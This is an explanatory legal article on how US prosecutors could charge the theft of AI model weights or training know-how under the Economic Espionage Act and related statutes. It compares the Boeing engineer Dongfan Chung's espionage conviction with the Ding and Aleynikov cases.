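# Prosecuting the theft of AI model weights and training know-how: what the Delta IV rocket espionage case shows

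## The law on stolen trade secrets, and what model weights and training recipes are

The Economic Espionage Act (EEA) of 1996 makes stealing a trade secret a federal crime in the United States. A trade secret is secret information that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect and that has economic value because it is secret. The Act created two offences in Title 18 of the US Code: economic espionage (section 1831), which involves a benefit to a foreign state, and theft of trade secrets (section 1832), the commercial form of the crime. An employee who left an AI company with a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), or with the knowledge of how to train one, could be charged with either offence or both. Neither of the two prosecutions most relevant to such a case involved an AI model.

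Dongfan "Greg" Chung, a Boeing engineer, kept about 300,000 pages of company documents at home. Prosecutors charged six of the documents as trade secrets, four on a Space Shuttle antenna and two on the Delta IV rocket. In July 2009, after a trial without a jury, a federal judge in California convicted him of economic espionage and of acting as an unregistered agent of China, among other charges. The judge sentenced him to 188 months in prison in February 2010. In *United States v. Chung* (Graber, 2011), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the convictions and the sentence in September 2011.

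Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, 2026). In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of each EEA offence, economic espionage and trade secret theft. On 20 August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved he intended or knew that his actions would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison for the thefts (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). As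 of 19 October, Ding was appealing (Rubenfeld, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, 2026).

### The two offences

The current text of both offences is in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section and the next section. Trial judges in the Ninth Circuit explain them to juries with the help of two of the circuit's model instructions, *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)* and *Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*. The prosecution must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt.

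| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent | The defendant intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner |
| Injury | No proof needed | The defendant intended or knew that the offence would injure an owner of the secret |
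| Commerce | No proof needed | The secret has to do with a product or service "used in or intended for use in" trade between US states or with other countries |
| Act | Knowingly taking, copying or sending the secret without authorization, or receiving, buying or possessing it while knowing that someone had stolen it or obtained it without authorization | The same |
| Maximum for a person, per count | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine |
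| Maximum fine for an organisation, per count | $10 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times that value, whichever is greater |

A foreign instrumentality is any entity, including an ordinary company, that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A foreign agent is an officer, employee, proxy, servant, delegate or representative of a foreign government. The benefit under section 1831 can be of any kind, including military, scientific or financial. Section 1832 does not require proof of a link to a foreign government, but it does require that the benefit be economic, and it adds the two requirements about injury and commerce.

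Both sections make it a crime merely to possess a trade secret if the person knows it was taken without authorization and has the required intent. The Ninth Circuit upheld Chung's six espionage counts because he had the documents and intended them to benefit China. The court did not need to find that any of the documents had reached a Chinese official. An engineer who keeps a stolen model on a drive at home could likewise be guilty before sending it to anyone.

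The commerce requirement is broader now than it was at the time of Chung's case. Until December 2012, section 1832 applied only to a secret "related to or included in a product" made for or placed in commerce. Congress then amended it to cover secrets related to a product or service used in commerce or intended for use in it. Most AI companies sell access to a model and keep the model itself, so "service" fits their business well. "Intended for use" should cover a model that a company has trained but not yet released.

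Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as the completed crime, but under the model jury instructions for both, prosecutors need not prove that the information was actually a trade secret. For attempt, they must show that the defendant reasonably believed it was one. For conspiracy, they must show that the defendant and at least one other person agreed to take information they reasonably believed was one. The instructions base this rule partly on Owens's opinion in *United States v. Liew* (2017), a case about DuPont's process for making the white pigment titanium dioxide. An insider who copied a decoy file, reasonably believing it was the real model, could still be charged with attempt.

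The maximum prison terms apply to each count, and a judge may go far below them, as Ding's sentence shows. Chung's sentence of 188 months was eight months longer than the maximum for a single espionage count, which was possible because the judge had convicted him on several. He faced a fine of up to $500,000 per count, a maximum that Congress raised to $5 million in January 2013. Section 1832 sets no specific amount for individuals, so the general rules of Title 18 apply, and Reuters gives the maximum under those rules as $250,000. Offenders must also pay restitution and can lose property that they gained from the crime or used in it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*.

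The Act gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This exception could matter to AI employees in particular. The immunity covers the disclosure, but not breaking into files to get the material.

### What is in a weights file, and what is in a recipe

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long series of calculations that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. Each belongs to a connection between two nodes of the network, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are good. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, their final values determine how the model performs. Developers store the weights in files that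 contain only numbers and labels for the network's layers. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Those numbers are costly to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes them as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing, and concludes that a thief could exploit them directly. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the report's first author, cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, and said costs were rising rapidly. The maximum fine for an organisation under the EEA takes into account the research and other reproduction costs that the theft saved it. Even the GPT-4 figure, if a court accepted it as the saving, would put the maximum at three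 times that amount, or $234 million.

A training recipe is the knowledge of how to produce such a file. It includes which data to use and in what proportions, the settings of the training run, the code, and what the developer learned from approaches it tried and dropped. Some of this is in documents and code, and some is only in engineers' heads. RAND uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. As a measure of how much they matter, it reports that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months across language models from 2012 to 2023.

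According to the Justice Department, Ding took the designs of Google's AI chips and network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer able to train and run large models. This material describes the systems Google uses to make its models. It includes neither model weights nor a training recipe, though it is closer to a recipe.

### Beside a rocket drawing

Copying a weights file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. The same is true of photocopying a drawing, and Chung downloaded hundreds of shuttle specifications from a Boeing database without removing any. Both sections of the EEA list copying, downloading and uploading among the prohibited acts, so a prosecutor does not need to show that the owner lost anything physical. Weights are easier to carry than paper files. Chung's binders filled a storage area beneath his house, while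 a whole frontier model could fit on a drive small enough for a pocket, and every further copy would be as good as the first. An engineer who remembers a training recipe can take it without copying anything.

A bigger difference between weights and a drawing is that a thief needs to know little else to use the weights. A drawing gives the shape and dimensions of a part. Whoever builds from it still has to find the right alloy, make the tools, work out the tests and then do the same for thousands of other parts. Weights are already the finished product. Running them takes a description of the network's layout, the table that converts text into numbers, and suitable software, and a thief with access to the weights may well have access to the rest. An unusual design could delay skilled engineers, but they would be setting up a model that already works, and they would not learn from it how to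 train the next one.

They would want the recipe to do that, and a recipe is much more like the drawing. Somebody has to carry it out, and the training run's success may depend on steps that nobody wrote down. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, but he would still have had to build it, even with the documents in hand.

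Weights and recipes also differ in the equipment they require. A rocket drawing is of little use without an aerospace industry. Running a single copy of a frontier model takes a server or a few servers full of AI chips, with enough memory to hold the weights, and serving millions of users takes many more. VentureBeat reports RAND's judgement that a malicious actor with the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. Someone with only the recipe must also pay for the training, although a good recipe lowers that cost. A buyer who is short of chips would therefore gain more, and sooner, from the weights.

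Rocket technology ages slowly. Chinese officials were asking Chung about aircraft and the shuttle in the 1980s, and he was still downloading and indexing shuttle specifications in 2003. AI secrets age much faster, if RAND's rate is any guide: the computing needed to match a given model halves about every eight months. Ding's thefts began in May 2022 and the jury returned its verdict in January 2026, about 44 months later. That is time for five halvings, so by the verdict a rival could have matched a model of May 2022 with roughly a thirty-second of the computing. The rate comes from models up to 2023 and measures the computing needed to catch up, not the market value of a secret, but it is hard to dispute that the value falls over time. At that rate, a secret technique that halves the computing needed for training is worth about eight months' lead, and less if competitors find it on their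 own. The weights themselves do not degrade, so a model that could help with a cyberattack on the day of the theft will have the same abilities years later, even if better models have become cheap by then.

### Which rulings bind other courts

A federal appeals court's published interpretation of a statute is a precedent that the trial courts below it must follow. The Ninth Circuit's reading of the EEA therefore binds federal judges in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. A judge in New York or Virginia answers to a different appeals court and may take the Ninth Circuit's reading as guidance or reject it. Graber noted that two appeals courts had disagreed over whom "the public" means in the Act's definition of a trade secret, but she left the question open because the answer did not affect Chung's appeal.

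A trial judge's ruling or a jury's verdict does not bind other courts. The reasoning in Chhabria's acquittal of Ding on the espionage counts is worth studying, but another judge, even one in the same courthouse, could let a conviction stand on similar evidence.

Chung's case carries the authority of an appeals court, but only on the points the court decided. The court held that a defendant's intent to benefit a foreign government is enough for section 1831, and that prosecutors need not prove the government directed or controlled the defendant. It did not rule on whether rocket designs are trade secrets, because Chung did not contest that finding for the two Delta IV documents. In reviewing the evidence, the court asked only whether any rational judge or jury could have convicted, viewing the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution. Its decision therefore means that evidence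 like that in Chung's case can support a conviction, though another jury could still acquit on the same evidence.

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Donald Olgado* (2024) concerned an Applied Materials employee who downloaded several thousand files containing trade secrets onto an external drive. That looks much more like a theft of model weights than Chung's binders do, but the decision is unpublished and, apart from narrow exceptions in the court's rules, is not precedent. The model jury instructions are not law either; they condense the statute and opinions such as *Liew*, and a trial judge can depart from their wording. A published opinion in Ding's appeal would bind the circuit's trial courts. However, the convictions he can still challenge are all for theft of trade secrets, so the opinion might settle a good deal about section 1832 but nothing about section 1831.

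## How the Boeing engineer was investigated and convicted

Chung was born in China in 1936 and became a US citizen in 1972. He spent most of his career as a stress analyst on the forward section of the Space Shuttle's body, first for Rockwell International and then for Boeing, which bought Rockwell's space division in 1996. He held a secret-level security clearance from 1973 until 2002. Boeing laid him off in September 2002, after he declined to follow part of the shuttle programme to Houston, and brought him back as a contractor in 2003 to help study the loss of the shuttle Columbia. He was still working there when federal agents came to his house. The fullest accounts of the case are Graber's appeal opinion and the July 2009 decision by the trial judge, Cormac Carney.

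### A lead from another case

Federal agents came across Chung while investigating Chi Mak, an engineer at a naval defence contractor, whom a jury later convicted of conspiring to export defence articles and acting as an unregistered foreign agent. When they searched Mak's home in October 2005, they found Chung's contact details in several address books. They interviewed Chung in April 2006. According to Carney, he told them that he had met Mak in 1992 through a "Mr. Gu", whom he described as an exchange scholar. But Chung's own journals, which the agents had not yet seen, recorded visits with Mak in 1990.

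"Mr. Gu" was Gu Weihao, a senior official at the China Aviation Industry Corporation, a Chinese government ministry. In June 2006, agents searched Mak's home again and found a letter that Gu had written to Chung on 2 May 1987. Gu asked for help with the design of a 150-seat airliner and with the shuttle, and thanked Chung for information he had already provided. He offered to pay for a trip to Guangzhou and suggested excuses for it, such as an invitation to Chung's wife from a Chinese art academy. He also wrote that Chung could pass information through Mak, a channel "much safer than others". Mak's home also contained an unaddressed list requesting aviation information. Graber writes that Mak had no access to such technology, so the FBI suspected the list was meant for Chung.

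The letter was 19 years old, so it could not show what Chung was doing in 2006. Agents began watching his house and searching his rubbish. In five searches in August and September, they found more than 1,000 pages of Boeing documents between the pages of Chinese-language newspapers. The documents included design drawings and material specifications for the shuttle and the International Space Station. Chung later said he had not wanted NASA documents flying around the dump. His journals mention getting rid of old newspaper 27 times between November 2004 and August 2006, so he had probably been doing this well before anyone interviewed him. Carney concluded that Chung was discarding parts of a collection he had largely finished with.

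On 11 September 2006, agents interviewed Chung again and, with his consent, searched his house. They found the 300,000 pages, about 250,000 of them in binders in the unfinished space under the house. The Justice Department's press releases put the total at "more than 250,000", and both judges at more than 300,000. The papers concerned the shuttle, the Delta IV, the F-15 fighter, the B-52 bomber and the Chinook helicopter. Agents also took letters from Chinese officials, lists of requests and the journals.

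Among the papers were more than 700 documents from the Shuttle Drawing System, a restricted Boeing database of specifications. About 600 of them carried a printed date and time. According to Carney, Chung printed 514 of those after learning that he would lose his job and before leaving for a visit to China in September 2002. On more than a third of the specifications he downloaded before that trip, he had used correction fluid to cover the user name, the time stamp or other details, including, in one case, a warning that the document was proprietary. Carney also found that Chung had written Mak's name and telephone numbers in Chinese on another document. The printed dates and times are the closest equivalent in this case to the server logs that investigators would look for after a theft of model weights.

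Chung told the agents that he was planning to write a book and that his supervisor, William Novak, had let him keep the papers. The claim about Novak led to a separate criminal charge against Chung.

### Six documents

To convict Chung of economic espionage for keeping his employer's papers at home, prosecutors had to prove that each item they charged contained trade secrets. A grand jury indicted him on 6 February 2008, almost 17 months after the search. The indictment had eight espionage counts, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing Engineer Charged with Economic Espionage in Theft of Space Shuttle* (2008), and the alleged secrets concerned the shuttle, the Delta IV and the C-17 military transport aircraft. Prosecutors later dropped two counts. These were probably the C-17 counts, because the six that went to judgment covered only the shuttle and the Delta IV. Five of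 the six rested on a single document each, and the other rested on an email and the papers that went with it.

Prosecutors used the rest of the collection as background, to show what Chung had been doing and for whom. They did not allege that even the shuttle specifications were trade secrets, although he had taken them from a restricted database and indexed them on his home computer. Neither judge explains how the government chose which documents to charge as trade secrets. One likely reason is that every extra document would have needed its own proof of secrecy, protection and value, and a Boeing engineer to explain it in court.

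Four of Chung's six documents were about a phased array antenna, which would have sat in the shuttle's skin in place of its movable dish. Two set out the tasks and working hours needed to install it, and one of these was the email, which was about the cost of cooling the antenna. The other two were slide presentations from March and May 1999 that gave the antenna's specifications, including its number of elements. NASA considered the antenna in the 1990s but decided not to put it on the shuttle.

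The two Delta IV documents were overviews of the Tail Service Mast, launch-pad equipment that feeds fuel to the rocket through hoses. The mast and its hoses together weigh more than two tons, and the system gets them out of the way by pulling them into a protective shelter in less than a second. It has two backups in case the first method fails. The first overview covered where the masts stand on the pad, how the hoses are arranged, the electrical requirements, the timing of each sequence and the ways of separating the mast from the rocket. The second had drawings and schematics, the design and test requirements, the procedures for checking the design, and an explanation of the backup release.

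A witness at the trial called the two papers a "do-it-yourself kit" from which another engineer could build the system, and Carney adopted the phrase. He found that a large team had spent five years developing the system, at a cost to Boeing of close to $50 million. The Associated Press' *First U.S. Economic Espionage Trial Wraps Up* reports that a prosecutor put the team at 30 engineers. The $50 million was for the mast system, not the rocket, and nobody presented it as the value of the two documents. Chung had no obvious reason to have either document, since the indictment said he never worked on the Delta IV, according to Scientific American's *Former Boeing engineer convicted of handing over trade secrets on the shuttle*.

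### The trial

The trial opened in Santa Ana on 2 June 2009. It was the first economic espionage case to reach trial, after six similar cases had settled, according to the Associated Press' *Engineer tried in spying case* (2009). Chung had waived a jury, so Carney, who had also sentenced Mak, decided the facts as well as the law.

The prosecutor, Greg Staples, argued that the papers were valuable for their detail. Some described ordinary work such as soldering, but done so that it would survive space travel. Chung's lawyer, Thomas Bienert, called his client a "pack rat" and showed the judge photographs of a house with papers on every surface and even in the bathtub. He said the antenna papers dealt only with how the equipment would affect the shuttle's body, and that there would be no evidence that anything had passed to China. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese-born engineer convicted of espionage*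 reports that Chung's lawyers eventually acknowledged he had provided some information decades earlier, in lectures at Chinese universities, but said all of it was public.

Bienert also argued that the charges came too late. Prosecutors had five years to bring them, so they could not charge a crime that ended before 6 February 2003, and most of the incriminating letters dated from the 1980s. But Carney ruled that possession, which Chung was charged with, is a continuing offence, so the five years start only when the person parts with the item. Chung still had all six documents in September 2006, so it made no difference when he had first taken them home. The indictment also accused him of concealing the documents, under another part of section 1831, but Carney did not decide that accusation because possession was enough to convict.

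Carney agreed with the defence that the law required the government to prove Chung knew the documents contained trade secrets, which the government had disputed. He then found that the government had proved it. Chung had signed confidentiality agreements and shown his identification at the gate every day, and he knew that Boeing did not let engineers keep proprietary papers at home.

Carney announced his verdicts on 16 July 2009.

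| Count | Charge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy to commit economic espionage | Guilty |
| 2 and 4 | Economic espionage: tasks and hours for the shuttle antenna | Guilty |
| 3 and 5 | Economic espionage: slide presentations on the antenna | Guilty |
| 6 and 7 | Economic espionage: Delta IV Tail Service Mast overviews | Guilty |
| 10 | Acting as an unregistered foreign agent | Guilty |
| 11 | Obstruction of justice | Not guilty |
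| 14 | False statement to federal agents | Guilty |
| 8, 9, 12, 13 and 15 | Various, including the two other espionage counts | Dismissed at the government's request |

The obstruction charge was based on a telephone call. Before the FBI could interview Chung's son, agents heard Chung tell him in Chinese to say that he did not remember the family's 1985 trip to China. Judge Carney believed the agents, but they had heard only Chung's end of the conversation. Carney could not rule out that the son had just said he remembered nothing, in which case Chung's reply would have been lawful.

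The false statement was Chung's claim that Novak had given him permission to take papers home. Novak testified that he had told his engineers to pack, store or throw away their papers when the group moved in 1999, and that he did not recall letting anyone take them home. Graber conceded that this testimony does not flatly contradict Chung, but she thought a judge could still use Boeing's general policy and its care in disposing of old papers to infer that he had lied.

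### Whether the documents reached China

Chung's espionage convictions were for possession with intent, not delivery, and no direct evidence showed that any of the six documents had left the United States. News reports of the verdict often misstated the crime. A Scientific American headline said he was convicted of "handing over" trade secrets, and JURIST's *Chinese-American first to be convicted under Economic Espionage Act* (2009) said he was convicted of stealing them and "turning them over to China".

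The mistake is understandable, because Chung did send other material to China. In the 1980s he wrote to a Chinese aircraft company about 27 manuals he had sent, 24 of them from Rockwell's B-1 bomber division. In April 2001 he gave talks on the shuttle at universities in Beijing and Shanghai. Carney also found that Chung had passed misappropriated Boeing information to China by mail, by sea freight, through Mak and through the Chinese consulate. But that finding concerns the collection in general and three decades of contact, and it does not trace any of the charged papers to a recipient.

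A delivery would have mattered most on Chung's last trip, since it fell within the five years. He flew to China on 27 December 2003, twelve days after he last modified his index of shuttle specifications. Graber wrote that there was no direct evidence of what Chung did there or whether he delivered any of the specifications. The specifications were not among the charged documents in any case.

One statement in Graber's opinion does suggest that rocket secrets reached Beijing, but it is weak evidence. In the passage on sentencing, she says that Chung "gathered and gave to Chinese officials" nonpublic information on several programmes, including the Delta IV. She cites no delivery to support this, and describes none for that rocket in her account of the evidence. None of the Chinese requests that the two judges describe mentions the Delta IV by name.

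### The appeal

Three appeals judges heard the case in February 2011 and affirmed all nine convictions. They also rejected Chung's complaints about the list found in Mak's home and about evidence that the government had disclosed late or not at all.

Graber upheld the conspiracy conviction, but only on the basis that Chung had conspired with Mak. Carney had found that Chung was still conspiring after February 2003 with a series of people, including consuls, aviation officials and a professor. Graber disagreed about seven of them because no evidence showed that they and Chung had been in contact within the five years. She also disagreed about Gu Weihao, who had last asked for information in 1988 and said he had retired in 1992. Chung had sent him a single letter in 2003, but nobody knew what it said, and it was not enough to show that their agreement had continued. The evidence about Mak was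 the old arrangement from the 1980s, the downloads and indexing, and the specification with his name on it. Graber called the question difficult, but she held that a judge could reasonably infer that the two men were still working together.

Chung's lawyers disputed only the antenna papers, so the appeals court's entire discussion of secrecy, protection and economic value concerns labour estimates and antenna specifications. Only Carney ruled that the Tail Service Mast papers were trade secrets.

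The lawyers probably chose the antenna papers because they had more to argue about. Boeing engineers had presented similar information at a conference that competitors attended, and two of the four documents had no proprietary marking. The lawyers had much less to argue about with the mast papers, because Boeing required its staff to lock up the hard copies every night and Carney had found that nothing in them was public.

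## Choosing the charge

The Congressional Research Service (2014) lists computer fraud, transporting stolen property and wire fraud as charges that often also apply to trade secret theft. It adds that a person charged with economic espionage may also face a charge of acting as an unregistered foreign agent and, occasionally, charges under the espionage laws. Chung faced several charges besides economic espionage, while Ding's indictment contained only the two EEA offences (Department of Justice, *United States v. Ding*, 2025).

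| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | Did Chung face it? | Fit with weights | Fit with a recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic espionage (section 1831) | A trade secret, and intent or knowledge that a foreign state will benefit | Yes, convicted | Good, given evidence about the foreign state | Good for documents and code |
| Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) | A trade secret tied to commerce, and intent to benefit someone other than its owner, who will be injured | No | Good since 2012 | Good for documents and code |
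| Unregistered foreign agent (section 951) | An agreement to act in the US under a foreign government's direction or control, without notifying the Attorney General | Yes, convicted | Good if an official gave directions | The same, and nobody has to define the recipe |
| False statements (section 1001) | A knowing, wilful and material lie in a federal matter | Yes, convicted | Depends on what the suspect tells agents | The same |
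| Export control | A wilful export, without a licence, of something that needs one | No | Weak at present | Weak at present |
| Espionage Act (sections 793 and 794) | Mishandling or passing on information about national defence, with the required state of mind | No | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Computer fraud (section 1030) | Entering a computer, or part of one, without the right to do so | No | Only if the weights were off limits to the engineer | The same |
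| Transporting stolen property (section 2314) | Moving stolen goods worth $5,000 or more across a state or national border | No | Poor for an upload, better for a company's own drive | Possible for papers |
| Wire fraud (section 1343) | A scheme to get property by deception, using electronic communications | No | Possible | Possible |

Section 1832 is the safest charge to start with against an engineer who copies a weights file, and section 1831 is worth adding if there is real evidence that a foreign state was involved. Prosecutors charged Ding under both sections for each of seven categories of secrets, so when Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, the theft counts remained. Chung's prosecutors would have had no theft counts to fall back on if Carney had doubted that Chung meant to benefit China.

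### Direction from a foreign government

Section 951 makes it a crime to act in the United States as a foreign government's agent without first notifying the Attorney General. The statute defines an agent as someone who agrees to operate under the direction or control of a foreign government or official, so prosecutors need evidence about both sides of that relationship. Section 1831 covers what the defendant did with a trade secret and why, so it can apply even if the foreign government that was meant to benefit has never heard of the defendant. For example, an engineer who copies weights, planning to offer them to a foreign ministry next month, has already committed economic espionage but is not yet an agent under Section 951.

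The foreign agent charge has a big advantage because it does not require a trade secret. If a foreign official directed an engineer to collect training methods, prosecutors can charge the engineer without proving that any particular method was secret or valuable.

Prosecutors had to show that Chung was still under Chinese direction after 6 February 2003, which was difficult because the last request from Gu Weihao in the evidence dated from 1988. Graber began with the 1980s, when Chung supplied information in response to specific requests. In 1985, for instance, a project manager at a Chinese state aviation company asked him about the fatigue life and structural design of aircraft and armed helicopters, and agents later found matching papers in his house. She then read Gu's 1987 letter as passing Chung on to Chi Mak, his new "handler".

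For the years after February 2003, Graber had evidence of the downloads, the trip to China, a letter to Gu whose contents nobody knew, the huge collection of papers and the pages hidden in newspapers. The indexing was the main link between these and China. Chung's journal recorded 21 sessions of entering and organising specifications in early 2003, and Graber thought a judge could infer that he did such tedious work because someone in China wanted him to.

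That connection is weak. Graber wrote that an official's directions do not necessarily last forever, and she held in the same opinion that the evidence did not show that Chung was still conspiring with Gu. The person directing Chung in 2003 was therefore either Mak, who was an engineer in California, or someone the evidence did not identify. The connection was enough for the appeals court's lenient test, but a jury in an AI case might well refuse to draw the same inference, so prosecutors would want messages that an official sent around the time of the theft.

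Prosecutors may find no instructions from a foreign government. An engineer who steals from an AI company may be working for a foreign start-up or hoping to found one, and section 951 does not cover directions from a private company. Ding's indictment describes a job offer from a Beijing start-up, his own company in Shanghai and a draft application to a Chinese government talent programme. As evidence that he intended to benefit China, it cites presentations and company plans but no instructions from an official, which is probably why he never faced a foreign agent charge.

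A false statement charge depends much less on what the engineer took, but the lie has to concern a federal matter. Chung told the FBI that his supervisor had let him keep the papers, which was enough to support the charge. Ding told the lies most useful to prosecutors to his employer, Google. In December 2023 he told a Google investigator that he had uploaded files as evidence of his own work. He also signed an affidavit saying that he had deleted every copy, without mentioning more than 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier. Lying to Google is not normally a federal false statement, but prosecutors can use such a lie to show that a defendant knew the copying was wrong.

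### Copied code and stolen goods

*United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, did the most to expose the gaps in the law on stolen files. Sergey Aleynikov was a programmer at the bank Goldman Sachs, where he wrote software for trading securities in fractions of a second. In 2009 he accepted a job paying more than $1 million a year at a start-up that planned to build a rival system within six months. On his last day at Goldman, he encrypted more than 500,000 lines of source code and uploaded them to a server in Germany, then deleted the encryption program and his command history. He later downloaded the code at home in New Jersey and took parts of it to Chicago on a laptop and a flash drive.

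A jury convicted him of transporting stolen property and of theft of trade secrets, and the judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison. In February 2012 the appeals court reversed both convictions because the wording of the two statutes did not cover what he had done. The court did not doubt that he had been dishonest or that the code was valuable.

The National Stolen Property Act covers "goods, wares, merchandise, securities or money". Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs relied on *Dowling v. United States*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision about bootleg records, which required that the physical item moved across the border be the same one that was stolen. Aleynikov had uploaded a copy of Goldman's code, so he took no physical object and Goldman could still use the code. Later storing the code on a laptop and flash drive did not make it a "good" under the statute, because it had to be one when it was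 stolen. Prosecutors pointed out that Congress had added the words "transmit" and "transfer" to the statute in 1988. Jacobs answered that Congress had electronic transfers of money in mind, and he declined to broaden the meaning of the statute's older words "to better accommodate the digital age".

Appeals courts in Denver, Chicago and Boston had already excluded purely intangible property. The Chicago case was about codes that truck drivers used to draw money at truck stops. The court called the codes "simply sequences of digits", which also describes a weights file well.

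The result depends on how the thief carries the material out. Jacobs left open what would happen if an employee took a disc or thumb drive belonging to the company. A year later, in *United States v. Agrawal*, the same court, the Second Circuit, upheld a stolen property conviction against a trader who had printed his bank's code on paper and taken the paper home. Two terabytes of weights are too much to print, but an engineer who walked out with them on the company's own drive would be in a much worse position than one who uploaded the same file. An engineer who memorised a recipe would have moved no goods at all. The Second Circuit does not bind judges in California, but with this much authority against the stolen property charge, a prosecutor there would have little reason to base a case about an upload on it.

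The outcome can differ under state law. New York prosecutors charged Aleynikov again under a state law against making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material, and in 2018 the state's highest court upheld his conviction. The court reasoned that the copied code took up physical space on the server's drive.

### Software that the owner never sells

The trade secret conviction failed for another reason. Section 1832 then applied only to a secret related to or included in a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. Jacobs read "placed in" as covering products already on the market, and "produced for" as covering products on their way there, such as prototypes. He concluded that Goldman's system was neither, because Goldman had no intention of selling or licensing it to anyone, and its profits from the system depended on nobody else having it. The trial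 judge had thought the system qualified because its whole purpose was to trade on financial markets. Jacobs objected that this reading would leave "placed in" with nothing to add to "produced for", since every product that a company sells was also made to be sold.

Section 1831 has no such limit, as Jacobs noted. If Aleynikov had taken the same code to help a foreign government, the limit would not have applied. It may also help explain why Chung faced no section 1832 charge, since four of his six documents concerned an antenna that NASA had decided not to install.

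Another judge on the panel, Guido Calabresi, reluctantly agreed with the result. He found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to exempt what Aleynikov did, and he hoped it would return to the issue. Congress did so within the year with the *Theft of Trade Secrets Clarification Act of 2012*, which became law on 28 December and replaced the phrase that had defeated this charge with the broader one in force today.

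Under the old wording, the weights behind a paid AI service would have looked much like Goldman's code, which Goldman also used but never sold. Jacobs left some room for a system designed to make something that passes in commerce, so prosecutors could have argued that the model produces text and software that customers pay for, but they would have had to win that argument first. Under the current wording, the paid service is enough, and the weights plainly relate to it.

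The case is less clear-cut for a model that a company uses only for its own research, which most resembles Goldman's system because no customer ever uses it. Prosecutors would say that the model relates to the products it helps to build, and the breadth of the word "related" supports that reading. A defence lawyer could still dispute it, at least if the company had no plans to release the model or anything made with it.

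### Access the engineer already had

Aleynikov was also charged with computer fraud, but the judge dismissed that charge before trial. Goldman had allowed him to use its computers and see the code, and the judge held that misusing permitted access was not an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Courts disagreed on that point until the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. A police sergeant in Georgia had used his own login to look up a license plate for money. The Court held that a person "exceeds authorized access" by entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to them, not by looking at permitted material for a bad reason.

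This rules out the charge for many insiders. Ding's job gave him access to confidential information about Google's data centres, according to his indictment, so a computer fraud count would have been difficult. The same would be true of an engineer whose work requires direct access to the weights. The charge fits somebody who borrows a colleague's login or gets around the permissions on a restricted server. Limiting access to the weights to very few people therefore increases the number of employees who could be charged with computer fraud for copying them. The Court did not decide whether a written policy is enough to put a file off limits or whether there has to be a technical barrier.

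Wire fraud can cover some of what these laws miss. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a business's confidential information is property under the fraud statutes, even though it is intangible. Wire fraud also carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, longer than either EEA offence. However, prosecutors must prove a scheme to deceive, and they would have little evidence of one if an engineer openly copied files and left. They would have had more evidence against Ding, who pasted material into a notes application and converted it to PDF files before uploading it. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China.

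### Export controls on rockets and on weights

American law has long restricted the export of technical data about rockets. A State Department official certified that Chung's antenna and Delta IV documents contained export-controlled data, and prosecutors put the certificate in evidence. The government later accepted that this was an error, because Chung's lawyers had no chance to question the official. Graber found the error harmless because the EEA does not require prosecutors to show that a document was export-controlled.

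An export charge would have required proof that the six documents had left the country, and there was no direct evidence that they had. Section 1831 covers an engineer who is still keeping the material at home. Once the engineer has sent it abroad, prosecutors can use export law, which doesn't require them to prove that the material was a trade secret or that the engineer wanted to help a foreign state. They must still prove that the engineer knew the export was unlawful.

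Model weights were briefly on the control list. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Its new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of the most powerful closed models (those with unpublished weights), with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

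The entry nevertheless stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. A new rule removed it on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), states that the agency never enforced the Diffusion Rule. A prosecutor who charged a theft during those months under the entry would have faced the obvious defence that the government had publicly disowned it.

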